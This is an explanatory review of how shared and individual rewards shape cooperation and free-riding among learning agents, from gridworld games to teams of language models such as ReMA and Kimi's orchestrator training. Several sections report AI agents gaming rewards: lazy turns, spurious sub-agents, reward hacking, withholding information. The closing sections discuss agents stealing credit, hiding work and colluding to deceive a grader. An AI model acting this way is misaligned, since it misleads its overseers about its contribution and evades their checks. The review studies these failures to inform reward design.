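Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps, between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent's own reward counts 2.5 times as much as each teammate's in Commons Harvest and twice as much in Clean Up. Under full team reward, agents would keep only 0.14.

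The Commons Harvest estimate is based on a clear jump between 0.33 and 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. The total at 0.29 counted as worse than the total at 0.25 because the difference had a p-value of 0.06, below the chosen cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimated range would have moved up to 0.29–0.33.

Before the exchange, three agents in one Clean Up run cleaned the river until apples appeared, then left to pick them and returned only when the apples ran out. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received part of the reward for the apples the other agents picked.

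Sharing more than necessary did not improve results. Willis and colleagues also trained agents without gradually lowering s, starting with agents that had only played alone. In both games, these agents did best at the self-interest level, ahead of full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn from their own actions. This fits the lazy-agent problem, but the differences in the table between the lower values of s are small enough to be due to chance.

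Removing the gain from defection also didn't produce the best possible behaviour. Even after they learned to cooperate, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single trained agent did alone. Under full team reward, all seven would have earned more if one had followed the solo strategy while the other six stayed in an empty corner, but the agents didn't learn to do this.

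The third game, *Externality Mushrooms*, wasn't a social dilemma, although it looked like one. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give 1 point to whoever eats them, and green ones, which give 2 points split equally among all five agents (0.4 each). Of two rarer kinds, one rewards only the other agents and the other destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green gets less at first but later receives a share whenever others eat the new green mushrooms.

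Even a purely selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green, but when Willis and colleagues trained agents in a full group from the start, the agents ate almost only red. Agents that began alone learned to eat green, probably because a lone agent gets the full 2 points. Reward exchange did not help and slightly lowered the total. A developer who saw only the red-eating agents could easily have blamed their incentives and shared more reward, when the agents had failed to learn that eating green was better for them.

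### Holmström's theorem

A well-known result in economics seems to rule out solving free-riding by sharing. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) studies workers who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each one works and each bears the burden of their own effort. It proves that no rule that divides exactly what the team produces among its members can make them all choose the efficient amount of effort.

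Suppose each unit of effort adds $1 to the output of a team of four, and an effort of e costs the worker e²/2 dollars. The team does best if everyone works up to e = 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it produces. Each worker then produces $1 at a cost of $0.50. But if the team splits its output equally, a worker gets only $0.25 of each extra dollar and stops at e = 0.25. Each worker ends up with $0.22 after the cost of effort, instead of $0.50.

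Unequal splits and fines don't solve the problem, and *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) explains why in a detailed version of the proof. When output falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked, so the pay rule has to deter every worker at once. At the efficient level, a worker who slacks saves about as much effort as the team loses in output, so each worker's pay must fall by at least about the full shortfall. With four workers, total pay must therefore fall by at least about four times the shortfall, but a rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay only by the shortfall itself.

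The problem disappears if the team can forfeit money when output falls short. For example, each worker could receive $0.90 if output reaches $4 and nothing otherwise. If the other three do their part, the fourth gains $0.40 by working and nothing by slacking. Holmström saw this as a role for an owner outside the team, and as a possible advantage of ordinary firms over partnerships. But it is also stable for nobody to work under this bonus, because a lone worker would have to put in $8 worth of effort to earn $0.90. A learning agent would face a similar difficulty, because it would get no reward to learn from until the whole team happened to succeed.

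Another solution is to measure more than total output. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient rules that pay out everything generally exist if the team's output has enough separately measured parts. Two such parts are enough for four workers who each choose a single level of effort.

The theorem applies differently to AI agents because a designer writes their whole reward. A worker's tiredness is outside the contract, but a trained agent's reward includes a penalty for effort only if the designer adds one, as Jha and colleagues did with their length penalty. The designer can then share that penalty along with the output. If each of the four agents in the example receives a quarter of the output minus a quarter of the total effort penalty, they all do best at e = 1. Rewards in training also don't have to add up to the team's output, since they are numbers and not money.

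If the designer shares only the output and leaves each agent with its own penalty for effort, agents again have an incentive to put in too little effort, as in Holmström's problem. Earlier training may also leave agents with habits that discourage cooperation as a private cost would. OpenAI's o3 withheld information in Yadav and colleagues' game even though sending it carried no penalty.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

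Developers can also change the amount of sharing during training. OpenAI Five was a group of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe, all five networks had the same weights. Each hero earned its own reward for things like collecting gold and staying alive. A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, then mixed this with the team's average:

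final reward = (1 − τ) × (own reward) + τ × (average reward of the five heroes).

This is another form of reward exchange, in which each hero keeps a share s = 1 − τ + τ/5 of its own reward, where τ is team spirit. A hero keeps 76% at a team spirit of 0.3 and 36% at 0.8. At 1, the team shares all reward equally.

Berner and colleagues wanted to end with full team reward because winning depends on the whole team. Early in training, however, full sharing would have rewarded or punished each hero for what the others did while it was still learning basic skills. Less sharing gave each hero a clearer signal about its own play, so the researchers raised team spirit gradually, from 0.3 to 1.0 over the ten-month project. OpenAI (2018) had earlier given the range as 0 to 1.

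Short comparison runs support the low starting value. Berner and colleagues rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. Training was fastest with no team spirit until agents reached about 125, but by the time they reached 150 to 175, a team spirit of 0.5 was fastest.

OpenAI expected a team spirit of 1.0, which means full sharing of rewards, to be best late in training but did not run that comparison. In a second full training run, it began raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 on day 13. The new agent matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1.0, so full sharing wasn't necessary to play at that level.

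Berner and colleagues also tried setting team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents its value, hoping they would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. They soon decided this wasn't helping and stopped.

### Paying everyone by the weakest result

A team-level reward can be the group's lowest score instead of its average. *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2022) tested this by giving every member of a group the score of its least successful member. Suppose four agents collect 10, 12, 14 and 16 pieces of food. If they are rewarded with the average, one more piece for any of them raises everyone's reward by 0.25. If they are rewarded with the lowest score, one more piece for the agent with 10 raises everyone's reward by 1, while one more piece for any other agent changes nothing unless that agent gives food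 to the one with 10.

The last-place agent's reward therefore reflects the full effect of its own effort, however large the group is. The other agents get no learning signal from collecting more. If two agents tie for last, neither can raise the reward by collecting more alone.

Schossau and colleagues tested the rule on four simulated agents that gathered food in a room and could hand it to one another. They evolved some groups with a genetic algorithm and trained others by reinforcement learning, repeating each experiment 40 times. They compared the lowest score with the average and the highest.

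Scoring evolved groups of clones by their lowest individual score or by their average produced about the same total amount of food, but only the lowest-score rule led to a nearly equal split. When the highest score counted, one agent got most of the food while the others kept out of its way or possibly gave it theirs. Groups of genetically different agents collected less than the best clone groups under all three rules. Reinforcement learning gave a similar pattern. A single policy controlling all four agents did better than four separate policies, and the lowest-score rule again produced the most even split.

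The journal version, *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (2025), adds a task in which agents cross an intersection. The lowest-score rule again made results more equal, and it also improved the group's performance. Schossau and colleagues argue that their rule is simpler than team spirit because developers don't have to find a suitable schedule for each task.

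These experiments show that the rule can make results more equal, but they don't show that it reduces free-riding. No group received individual rewards for comparison, and agents could gather food without cooperating. An equal split of food also doesn't prove that the agents did equal work, since they could pass food to one another.

The rule can also discourage a useful division of labour. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up picked no apples, so if everyone's reward had equalled the smallest harvest, all seven agents would have received no reward.

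## Small teams and reshuffled groups of learning agents

The full-time cleaner in Clean Up needed a share of the reward for apples others picked, but it may not have needed a share from all six teammates. Developers can divide a population into small teams that share rewards only among their members, and they can also keep changing which agents work together. Researchers have tried both with simulated learning agents.

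### Small teams in a prisoner's dilemma

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, trained 30 agents on a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, an agent met a partner and chose whether to cooperate, which lost it 1 point and gave the partner b points, or defect, which changed neither agent's score. The researchers divided the agents into equal teams, ranging from 30 teams of one to a single team of 30, and teammates split all their points equally. Partners were equally likely to come from any team. An agent could see its partner's team, but not its partner's identity or past actions.

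Suppose b is 5 and each team has six members. When an agent cooperates with a teammate, their team loses 1 point and gains 5, so each member gains 4/6 = 0.67. If the agent cooperates with an outsider instead, its team only loses the 1 point, or 0.17 per member. Agents therefore do best by cooperating with teammates and defecting against everyone else.

When b was 2, they learned to do this. When b was 5 or 10, they also cooperated with outsiders, and every population with teams of at least two earned about as much as the one in which all 30 agents shared rewards. The agents weren't returning favours, because they couldn't see how a partner had behaved before.

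*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), a follow-up with 25 agents, suggests that part of the explanation is the strong reward for cooperating with teammates. The payoffs fit this idea. With b = 2, the gain from cooperating with a teammate equals the gain from defecting against an outsider. With b = 5 it is four times as large, and with b = 10 it is nine times as large. Each agent used one neural network for both kinds of partner, so learning to cooperate with teammates may have overridden learning to defect against outsiders. If so, cooperation between teams was a learning error that happened to benefit everyone, and better learners might defect against outsiders instead.

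### Dividing the work in Cleanup

Radke and colleagues also trained six agents in *Cleanup*, a version of the Clean Up game, in which picking an apple earns 1 point. They ran each team structure eight times, for 160 million steps per run.

*The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems* (Radke, 2023) compares ways of sharing rewards among six agents that can clean or pick apples. When each agent kept its own reward, five typically free-rode on a single cleaner and few apples grew. When all six shared rewards, four typically cleaned and two picked. With two teams of three or three teams of two, two agents cleaned and four picked, and both team structures earned 33% more than full sharing. Radke notes that earlier research had assumed full sharing would do best.

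Full sharing had already removed the gain from free-riding. All six agents would have earned more if two of the four cleaners had switched to picking, so they had the right incentives but failed to find the better division of labour. Radke and colleagues think the cleaners received so much reward from the two pickers that training did little to push them towards picking.

In the follow-up, Radke and colleagues mixed individual and shared rewards. The table shows the average reward per agent in Cleanup.

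| What each agent receives | Share of its own reward it keeps | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of all six agents' rewards | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 20% its own reward, 80% shared among all six | 0.33 | 305.5 |
| 20% its own reward, 80% shared with one partner | 0.60 | 299.4 |
| 40% its own reward, 60% shared with one partner | 0.70 | 249.8 |

In the second row, an agent's own reward counts 2.5 times as much as each other agent's, close to the ratio at the self-interest level that Willis and colleagues measured in Clean Up. The extra individual reward drew two more agents into picking, while the remaining two still received enough reward from the others to keep cleaning.

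In the last row, where there was too little sharing, one pair split into a cleaner and a picker. In another pair, the agent that did some cleaning also picked apples and free-rode on the first pair's cleaner, so the river never had the equivalent of two full-time cleaners.

Small teams also allowed free-riding between teams. When the agents formed three pairs and shared everything within each pair, two pairs supplied one cleaner each and the third supplied none. Total reward stayed high because two cleaners were enough, but the third pair gained at the expense of the others. Rewards were more equal with two teams of three.

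These results show that full sharing isn't always best, at least for agents that learn separately, but they don't show that small teams are generally better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is highest when everyone cooperates, and agents that shared everything learned to do that. Small teams did better only in Cleanup, where the agents had to divide into different roles.

### Why larger teams can learn less

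*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) explains the advantage of small teams with two theorems. The first concerns actions, such as cleaning, that earn nothing themselves but make a reward available elsewhere. In the paper's simplest example, agents move between two places, and visiting the first makes a reward available at the second. An agent on its own gets nothing when it visits the first place, but an agent in a team gets a share if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment.

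If each teammate has a probability ζ of not collecting at a given moment, the probability that at least one of them is collecting is

1 − ζ^(n−1)

in a team of n. With ζ = 0.5, this rises from 50% in a pair to 97% in a team of six. Visiting the switch is therefore more likely to bring an immediate reward in a larger team.

However, an agent also receives a teammate's reward while doing something useless. The theorem explains why a useful action no longer looks worthless, but not why it would look better than idling. To see it as better, an agent has to learn that its visits to the switch lead to more reward.

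The second theorem concerns this kind of learning. The team reward is the average of n individual rewards, so it varies less as the team grows and eventually stays close to a constant no matter what any one agent does. Radke and colleagues conclude that the information the team reward carries falls to zero as the team grows without limit.

Their proof depends on the average reward becoming less variable. A developer could offset that by multiplying the rewards, but the difficulty would remain, as in the public goods game, because the other members' rewards would vary more too. If all members' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, an agent's own reward accounts for half of the variation in a pair's reward but only about 3% in a team of 30. That share is never zero in a real team, so more experience or a better training method could compensate for its small size.

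The theorems suggest that an intermediate size may be best, but they don't say which. To look for it, Radke and colleagues trained teams of different sizes in four environments:

- In a version of the switch example with two extra, useless places, a single agent earned 25% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 67%. Pairs also came closest to the ideal pattern of visits.
- In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most per member. Half of each team cleaned and half picked. In teams of six, two of the three cleaners often covered the same stretch of river.
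- In *Neural MMO*, a larger simulated world where agents need both food and water, single agents earned nothing. Teams of two to four did best, and members of larger teams got in one another's way.
- In a prisoner's dilemma where about 97% of partners came from the other team, agents with one teammate learned to cooperate widely. Agents in teams of 30 ended up choosing almost at random.

In Cleanup and Neural MMO, a larger team also meant more agents on a map of the same size. Six agents have to split the same orchard that two would, so reward per member could fall even if every agent learned perfectly. The earlier Cleanup experiments avoid this problem because they always used six agents and changed only who shared rewards with whom.

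Team size alone doesn't determine whether agents learn. In the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, 30 agents shared one reward and still learned to cooperate. Every partner was a teammate, so cooperating always raised the shared reward. In the later experiment, agents rarely met a teammate, and defecting against an outsider raised each member's reward by only 1/30 of a point.

### Agents that adjust their own sharing

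Because the best amount of sharing depends on the task, Radke and Tilbury (2023), in *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, proposed letting each agent learn how much to share. Each agent has two policies. One chooses actions in the game at every step. The other occasionally changes how the agent divides its reward among itself, its team and the whole population, in increments of 20 percentage points. This second policy learns from the rewards that follow each change.

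In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) tested six agents, grouped into three pairs, in Cleanup. All agents began with full reward sharing and could change their sharing settings every 96 episodes. They earned 34.2% more than agents that stayed with full sharing. Agents that always shared only within their pair earned slightly more than both, but their rewards were less equally distributed.

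Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned settings fixed from the start. These agents earned the highest average reward in the study, slightly more than the fixed pairs, and their rewards were much more equal. Part of the improvement may have come from keeping the settings constant, since the original agents kept trying random changes 20% of the time.

Letting agents choose how much to share creates another social dilemma. Each agent puts some fraction of its reward into a common pool and receives a share of the pool proportional to that fraction. Suppose a picker earns 10 and a cleaner earns 0. If both put in everything, each receives 5. If the picker puts in only half, it keeps 5 and gets back a third of the 5 in the pool, for a total of 6.7, while the cleaner gets 3.3. The picker gains unless the cleaner responds by cleaning less. Sharing didn't collapse in this experiment,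 but it might with longer training or more capable agents.

### Evolving reward functions in reshuffled groups

Radke's teams had fixed members. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) instead drew a new group of five agents from a population of 50 for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest where picking too fast stops apples from growing back. In both games, an agent could also give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another agent.

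Each agent's reward combined the points it earned in the game with a reward from an internal *reward function*, a very small neural network that took in the recent rewards of all five players. This function could, for example, reward an agent whenever another player ate an apple.

Policies changed quickly through reinforcement learning, while reward functions changed slowly through evolution. The program copied the more successful reward functions with small random changes. In one version, each agent had its own reward function, and the program measured the function's success by that agent's points. In the other version, all five agents in an episode used the same function, and the program measured its success by the group's total points. The program still copied policies according to each agent's individual points.

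Wang and colleagues also compared groups formed at random with groups of agents that had similar records. In Cleanup, an agent's record was how much it had cleaned in its last episode. In Harvest, the record was how far the agent's reward had fallen below the group's average.

| Grouping | Internal reward function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No cooperation in either game |
| Random | Owned by each agent | No cooperation in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
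| Random | Shared by the group | High rewards in both games |
| Like with like | None | No better than random grouping |
| Like with like | Owned by each agent | High rewards in both games |

Grouping similar agents wasn't enough for cooperation without an internal reward function. Even among cooperators, an agent trained only on its own points still earns more by leaving the cleaning to others, so learning probably eroded any cooperation among the grouped agents. When each agent had its own internal reward function, evolution favored functions that made agents help others, because grouping placed those agents with similar helpers.

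Shared reward functions worked without such grouping. In the theoretical models, random re-forming usually defeats cooperation because helpers are no more likely than defectors to be grouped with other helpers. Wang and colleagues mixed the policies at random, but the five agents in a group always had the same reward function. A function that encouraged exploitation would make all five exploit one another and lower the group's total. In the Price equation, selection on reward functions therefore had no within-group term. Each function also guided many different sets of agents, so good or bad luck with any one set mattered less.

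Having the same reward function doesn't produce cooperation by itself. The agents without internal functions all followed the same rule, to earn points for themselves, and they defected. Cooperation appeared when the group's total decided which shared functions survived. Wang and colleagues did not test individually owned functions scored by the group's total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of making members alike from the effect of scoring the group. Muir's hen experiment has the same limitation, because he both housed the hens with relatives and scored them by the cage.

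Fines explain part of the difference in Harvest. Agents with individually owned functions fined one another more than those with shared functions based on past rewards, and each fine destroyed 51 points in total. Shared functions based on players' expected future rewards were less stable and generally worse, probably because agents first had to learn to predict those rewards.

The evolved functions also differed between the games. In Cleanup, finding other agents' rewards rewarding was enough. In Harvest, the functions were more complex, perhaps because they also had to discourage picking too much. This suggests that no single formula for combining individual and group rewards suits every task, though Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with full sharing.

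Wang and colleagues' error bars show variation among agents in a population. These agents are not independent of one another, so the error bars don't show how much results would differ if the whole experiment were repeated. Every agent's reward function also used perfect information about the other players' rewards. The like-with-like method needed a reliable measure of cooperation, but the one for Harvest could give an unskilled picker the same score as a restrained one. Wang and colleagues propose studying noisy signals and deception next.

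### Beyond small gridworlds

Cleanup and Harvest are *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which agents move between squares on a map. Researchers still rely on them heavily. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine such environments, based mainly on Melting Pot, the collection that Willis and colleagues used. Training in Melting Pot can require more than 1,000 processors. Guo and colleagues report training at least 50 times faster on a machine with 14 processors and one graphics chip. This makes it easier to repeat experiments and try more team sizes, but the agents still inhabit small grids.

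The learning methods may matter more than the grids. Radke's agents learned separately from a shared reward, without knowing which of them had earned it. Other methods address this problem by training agents centrally. *Value decomposition*, for example, learns to split the team's expected reward into a part for each agent. Radke and colleagues left out such methods because the methods require a fully cooperative population and access to every agent's training. A company that trains its whole team of agents can meet both requirements. For such a company, full sharing with better credit assignment might match or beat small teams, but these experiments don't compare the two.

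Separate learning also made it easier for agents to take different roles. Guo and colleagues point out that agents with their own networks can keep distinct policies, while a shared network trains faster but risks making the agents behave alike. The agents in many language-model teams run on the same weights, so they need different instructions or information to divide the work. If their roles are already assigned, small teams may help these agents less than they helped Radke's.

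The agents in Cleanup and Harvest could move, clean and punish, but they couldn't send messages. These experiments therefore test whether shared rewards reduce free-riding but not whether they make agents honest with one another.

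## Language models trained on a shared reward

Unlike the agents in those simulated orchards, language models can tell one another what they know, and a shared reward gives them no reason to withhold it. Training can still produce lazy agents that leave the work to their teammates. Peter Sunehag and colleagues described one way this happens in a 2017 paper that introduced value decomposition for simulated agents. Suppose one agent has learned to do a task and a second hasn't. When the second tries things out, it mostly gets in the first one's way and lowers the shared reward, so it learns to do nothing.

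### A team of two in which one stopped working

Zhang and colleagues found lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents solve maths problems together. A planner breaks the problem down and checks progress, and a solver does the calculations. They take turns, and both run on the same weights with different instructions. Training gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, based only on the final outcome. This is full team reward, so neither agent has a reward of its own.

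Even so, the solver often left its turn blank or copied what the planner had written. One problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner did the calculation itself and got 7!/2! = 2,520, which accounts for the repeated L but not the repeated E. The solver wrote nothing, the planner declared the problem finished, and the solver submitted 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

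Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's contribution by comparing the model's predictions for the next turn with and without access to that turn's text. They expressed the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. If a turn shifts the odds between two possible next words from 50–50 to 80–20, the divergence is about 0.2. A blank turn scores close to 0. A high score doesn't prove that a turn was useful, because a misleading turn also changes what follows.

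Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the planner's influence grew, while the solver's rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. The team's score on 500 problems went from 75.0% to 74.4%. That is only three problems, so training may not have made the team worse, but it didn't help. Instructions not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6% and made the solver somewhat more influential, though still less so than before training.

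### Why training favoured short conversations

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how ReMA weights turns during training. To keep long conversations from dominating, it divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the attempt. Suppose two attempts begin the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training more strongly reinforces the choices that led to the short conversation.

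More generally, let T_short and T_long be the numbers of turns, and let κ be the size of a turn's update in the long attempt relative to the short one, before the division. After the division, the turn in the short attempt has

(T_long / T_short) / κ

times as much effect as the turn in the long one. In the example, this is 2 if κ is 1. During the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied turns were shorter on average than other attempts, so the division would have reinforced laziness whenever a lazy attempt succeeded.

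The argument is weaker for failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises short failures less than long ones, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number makes the penalty on each turn larger. The division should therefore encourage laziness only while lazy attempts succeed often enough, which is plausible early in training, on problems the planner can solve alone.

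### Rewarding influence

Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added two rewards for individual turns, each weighted a tenth as much as the reward for the final outcome. One goes to turns that have more influence on the next turn. A single conversation gives only a rough estimate of influence, so the program averages over turns that express nearly the same idea in different attempts.

The other reward addresses a side effect of longer conversations, which give the solver more chances to get stuck on an early mistake. The solver can now discard its earlier work and start again. It receives a reward if ignoring that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty if it does the reverse.

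The table shows average scores, in percent, on seven sets of maths problems.

| Model size (parameters) | One trained agent | Two untrained agents | Two agents trained with ReMA | Two agents trained with the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

At every model size, two agents trained with ReMA did worse than one agent trained alone, but with the changes, two agents did better than one. The smallest gaps could be due to chance, because one of the test sets has only 30 problems and counts as much as the others. ReMA's training was also unstable. With the 7-billion-parameter model, its reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, while training with the changes stayed stable.

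Zhang and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter model on four of the sets, leaving out one change at a time. The average was 41.0 with ReMA and 50.0 with all the changes. It was 45.0 when they kept the division by turns, 43.6 without the reward for influence and 47.2 without restarts, so correcting the division alone did not produce the full gain. Some of the improvement may have little to do with laziness, because the researchers first taught the model to restart by showing it worked examples of recovering from mistakes.

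### Difference rewards

Measuring influence is a cheap way to estimate what a member adds. A *difference reward* measures it directly, as the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that member:

D_i = (team's result) − (team's result without member i).

Suppose three agents search for facts, and the team scores one point for each different fact. Agent A finds five facts that nobody else finds. B finds three, and C finds two of the same facts as B. The team scores 8 points.

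| Agent | Facts found | Team's result without it | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Under full team reward, all three agents would get the same amount, so their rewards wouldn't show that C's work was redundant. With a difference reward, C gets nothing until it finds something new. If it finds two new facts instead of repeating B's, the team's result rises to 10 and C's reward rises to 2. C can't change the result the team would have had without it, so its reward changes by the same amount as the team's result. Each agent has the same incentives as under full team reward, but its reward contains less noise from its teammates' work.

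The *Shapley value* in the last column is the average of what a member adds to the team's result, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. B and C each get half the credit for the two facts they both found, and the values add up to the team's result. COMA, an older method for simulated agents, keeps the member in the team but compares the expected result of its action with the average for the actions it might have taken.

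These methods take a lot of computation when the members are language models. A difference reward requires another run of the task without each member, so a training method that makes eight attempts at a problem with 100 sub-agents needs 800 extra runs. Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the team, which means 8 subsets for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Language model outputs are also partly random, so two runs with the same members can end differently, and each comparison may need several reruns.

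In long runs, it may be unclear what "without this member" means. Many teams have an *orchestrator*, an agent that creates sub-agents and assigns them work during the run. If a developer removes one sub-agent, the orchestrator might do the work itself, create a replacement or change its whole plan. In the survey of language-model teams, Zhang points out that developers can't tell from records of finished runs what would have happened if the orchestrator had not created a sub-agent at a given moment, unless training also included runs from comparable starting points in which it didn't create one.

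A method called C3 replaces single messages with alternatives and estimates how the result changes, rather than removing agents. The computation required grows at least in proportion to the number of messages. C3 is the only one of the 84 works in Zhang's collection that estimates the effect of individual messages this way. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published method that would make such comparisons practical for runs of a thousand steps or more.

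### What sub-agents earn in current systems

Developers have mostly chosen simpler rewards. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent that divides a broad search among sub-agents, which work in parallel and send back what they find. The agents all run on one model with 4 billion parameters, and all get the same credit, based mainly on how well the final table of facts matches the correct one. Xu and colleagues avoided finer credit assignment because they thought it could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

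Xu and colleagues did adjust for team size, by averaging the update over the agents in each attempt. Without this adjustment, an attempt with ten agents would normally affect training more than an attempt with two, because it produces more text. This can teach the lead agent to keep creating sub-agents that don't improve the answer. The averaging resembles ReMA's division by turns and may have a similar side effect, in that each agent's behaviour gets less reinforcement in a large successful team than in a small one.

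On WideSearch, a test of broad searches, the trained team scored 40.0%, compared with 31.2% for a team using the original model and 28.1% for a single agent of the same size. A full team reward can therefore work well for language models. But the score measures only the final table, so it doesn't show whether every sub-agent contributed.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, mix team and individual rewards. In their method, M-GRPO, a main agent answers research questions with the help of a sub-agent that searches the web. The two have separate weights. The main agent's reward depends almost entirely on whether its answer is correct. The sub-agent's reward is

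The reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.1 on valid format, 0.4 on whether the main agent's answer is correct, and 0.5 on the quality of the sub-agent's work, as judged by another language model.

If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a sub-agent that uses the right format earns these amounts:

| | Main agent is right | Main agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives full marks | 1.0 | 0.6 |
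| Judge gives no marks | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A sub-agent that free-rides on a successful main agent loses half of the possible reward, but one that scores well with the judge without helping the team still earns 0.6. Hong and colleagues argue that more weight on the final answer would punish good sub-agents for the main agent's mistakes, while more weight on the judge would let sub-agents pursue high marks that don't help the team. They call the balance crucial but don't test other weights. In their experiments, training both agents worked better than training only the main agent on three sets of research questions.

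### Kimi's rewards for delegating

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training that model with Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which freezes the sub-agents and trains only the orchestrator. Freezing the sub-agents prevents them from learning to be lazy but also from improving, which may be why M-GRPO did better when both agents were trained.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = r_perf + λ1 × r_parallel + λ2 × r_finish.

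The performance term, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final answer, which is the developers' real goal. But an orchestrator trained on this term alone may learn to do everything itself, even though delegating would work better. Kimi calls this *serial collapse*. Much the same happened in ReMA, where the planner ended up doing the solver's work.

The parallel term, r_parallel, counters serial collapse by rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, though Zhang describes it as a reward for finishing faster than one agent would. If the term only rewards creating sub-agents, the orchestrator can get more reward by creating many with nothing useful to do, which Kimi calls *spurious parallelism*.

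The finish term, r_finish, rewards completed sub-tasks, so the orchestrator gains less from creating idle sub-agents. It could presumably still collect this reward by assigning many trivial sub-tasks.

To limit such gaming, the developers gradually reduce the weights λ1 and λ2 to zero, so that the reward eventually depends only on performance. They haven't published the exact schedule. Zhang warns that an orchestrator may go back to working alone as the bonuses shrink, especially if they disappear abruptly.

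Running many agents at once doesn't necessarily save time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested language models as orchestrators and compared how long their sub-agents' work took with how long it would have taken one task at a time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The comparison can't show whether PARL's bonuses were responsible, since the two models differ in many other ways.

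### Paying for judged contributions

If lazy agents survive because everyone gets the same reward, rewarding each agent for its own contribution could help. But Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), argues that this creates new reasons to deceive. A judge can reward only the contribution an agent appears to have made. An agent can appear to contribute more by doing more work, by claiming credit for a teammate's work, or by hiding its own work so that nobody else can claim it.

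Anderson's example is a group of research agents that can all see one another's changes to shared code. If training reinforces whichever agent made the best contribution, agents may learn to make their changes hard for others to follow. Anderson also expects free-riding. An agent that can take credit for other agents' work has less need to do its own. Rewarding agents for judged contributions should therefore reduce free-riding only as far as the judge can tell who did what.

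Full team reward removes the motive to steal credit, because every agent gets the same amount no matter who did the work. But agents can still be lazy. Anderson also notes that fully cooperative training can be dangerous, since OpenAI believes such training made its agents more willing to defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident.

Hiding work can increase an agent's reward even when there is no judge to persuade. Suppose agent A in the fact-finding example passes its five facts to B, and B includes them in its own report. If the program reruns the search without A, B never learns those facts, so A's difference reward is still 5. But if the program saves time by just deleting A's report from the finished work, the facts remain in B's report, so A gets nothing and would have received a higher reward by keeping the facts to itself.

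Adding another language model to watch for such behaviour may not help much. Anderson argues that as long as it brings high rewards, agents will be under pressure to do it more subtly or to collude in hiding it from the grader.

Anderson cites no experiment in which agents steal credit or hide their work because of how they are rewarded. Some evidence suggests that rewarding individual contributions can help. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model judged each move by simulated agents. In one task, two agents had to press different switches to open a door. The judge assessed whether each agent's move helped the team, assuming that its teammate would do its best, so that no agent would learn to make up for a lazy partner. The agents learned faster and received more reward than agents trained with standard methods. But the judge worked from a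 description of the agents' positions and actions, so the agents could not make false claims to it. Language-model agents could, because they often write the reports that a judge reads.

Before settling on their own remedy, Zhang and colleagues tried scoring every turn in ReMA with a separate judge model trained to assess mathematical reasoning. Training collapsed after 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, but their evidence is a curve of falling rewards, which doesn't show what the agents were doing.

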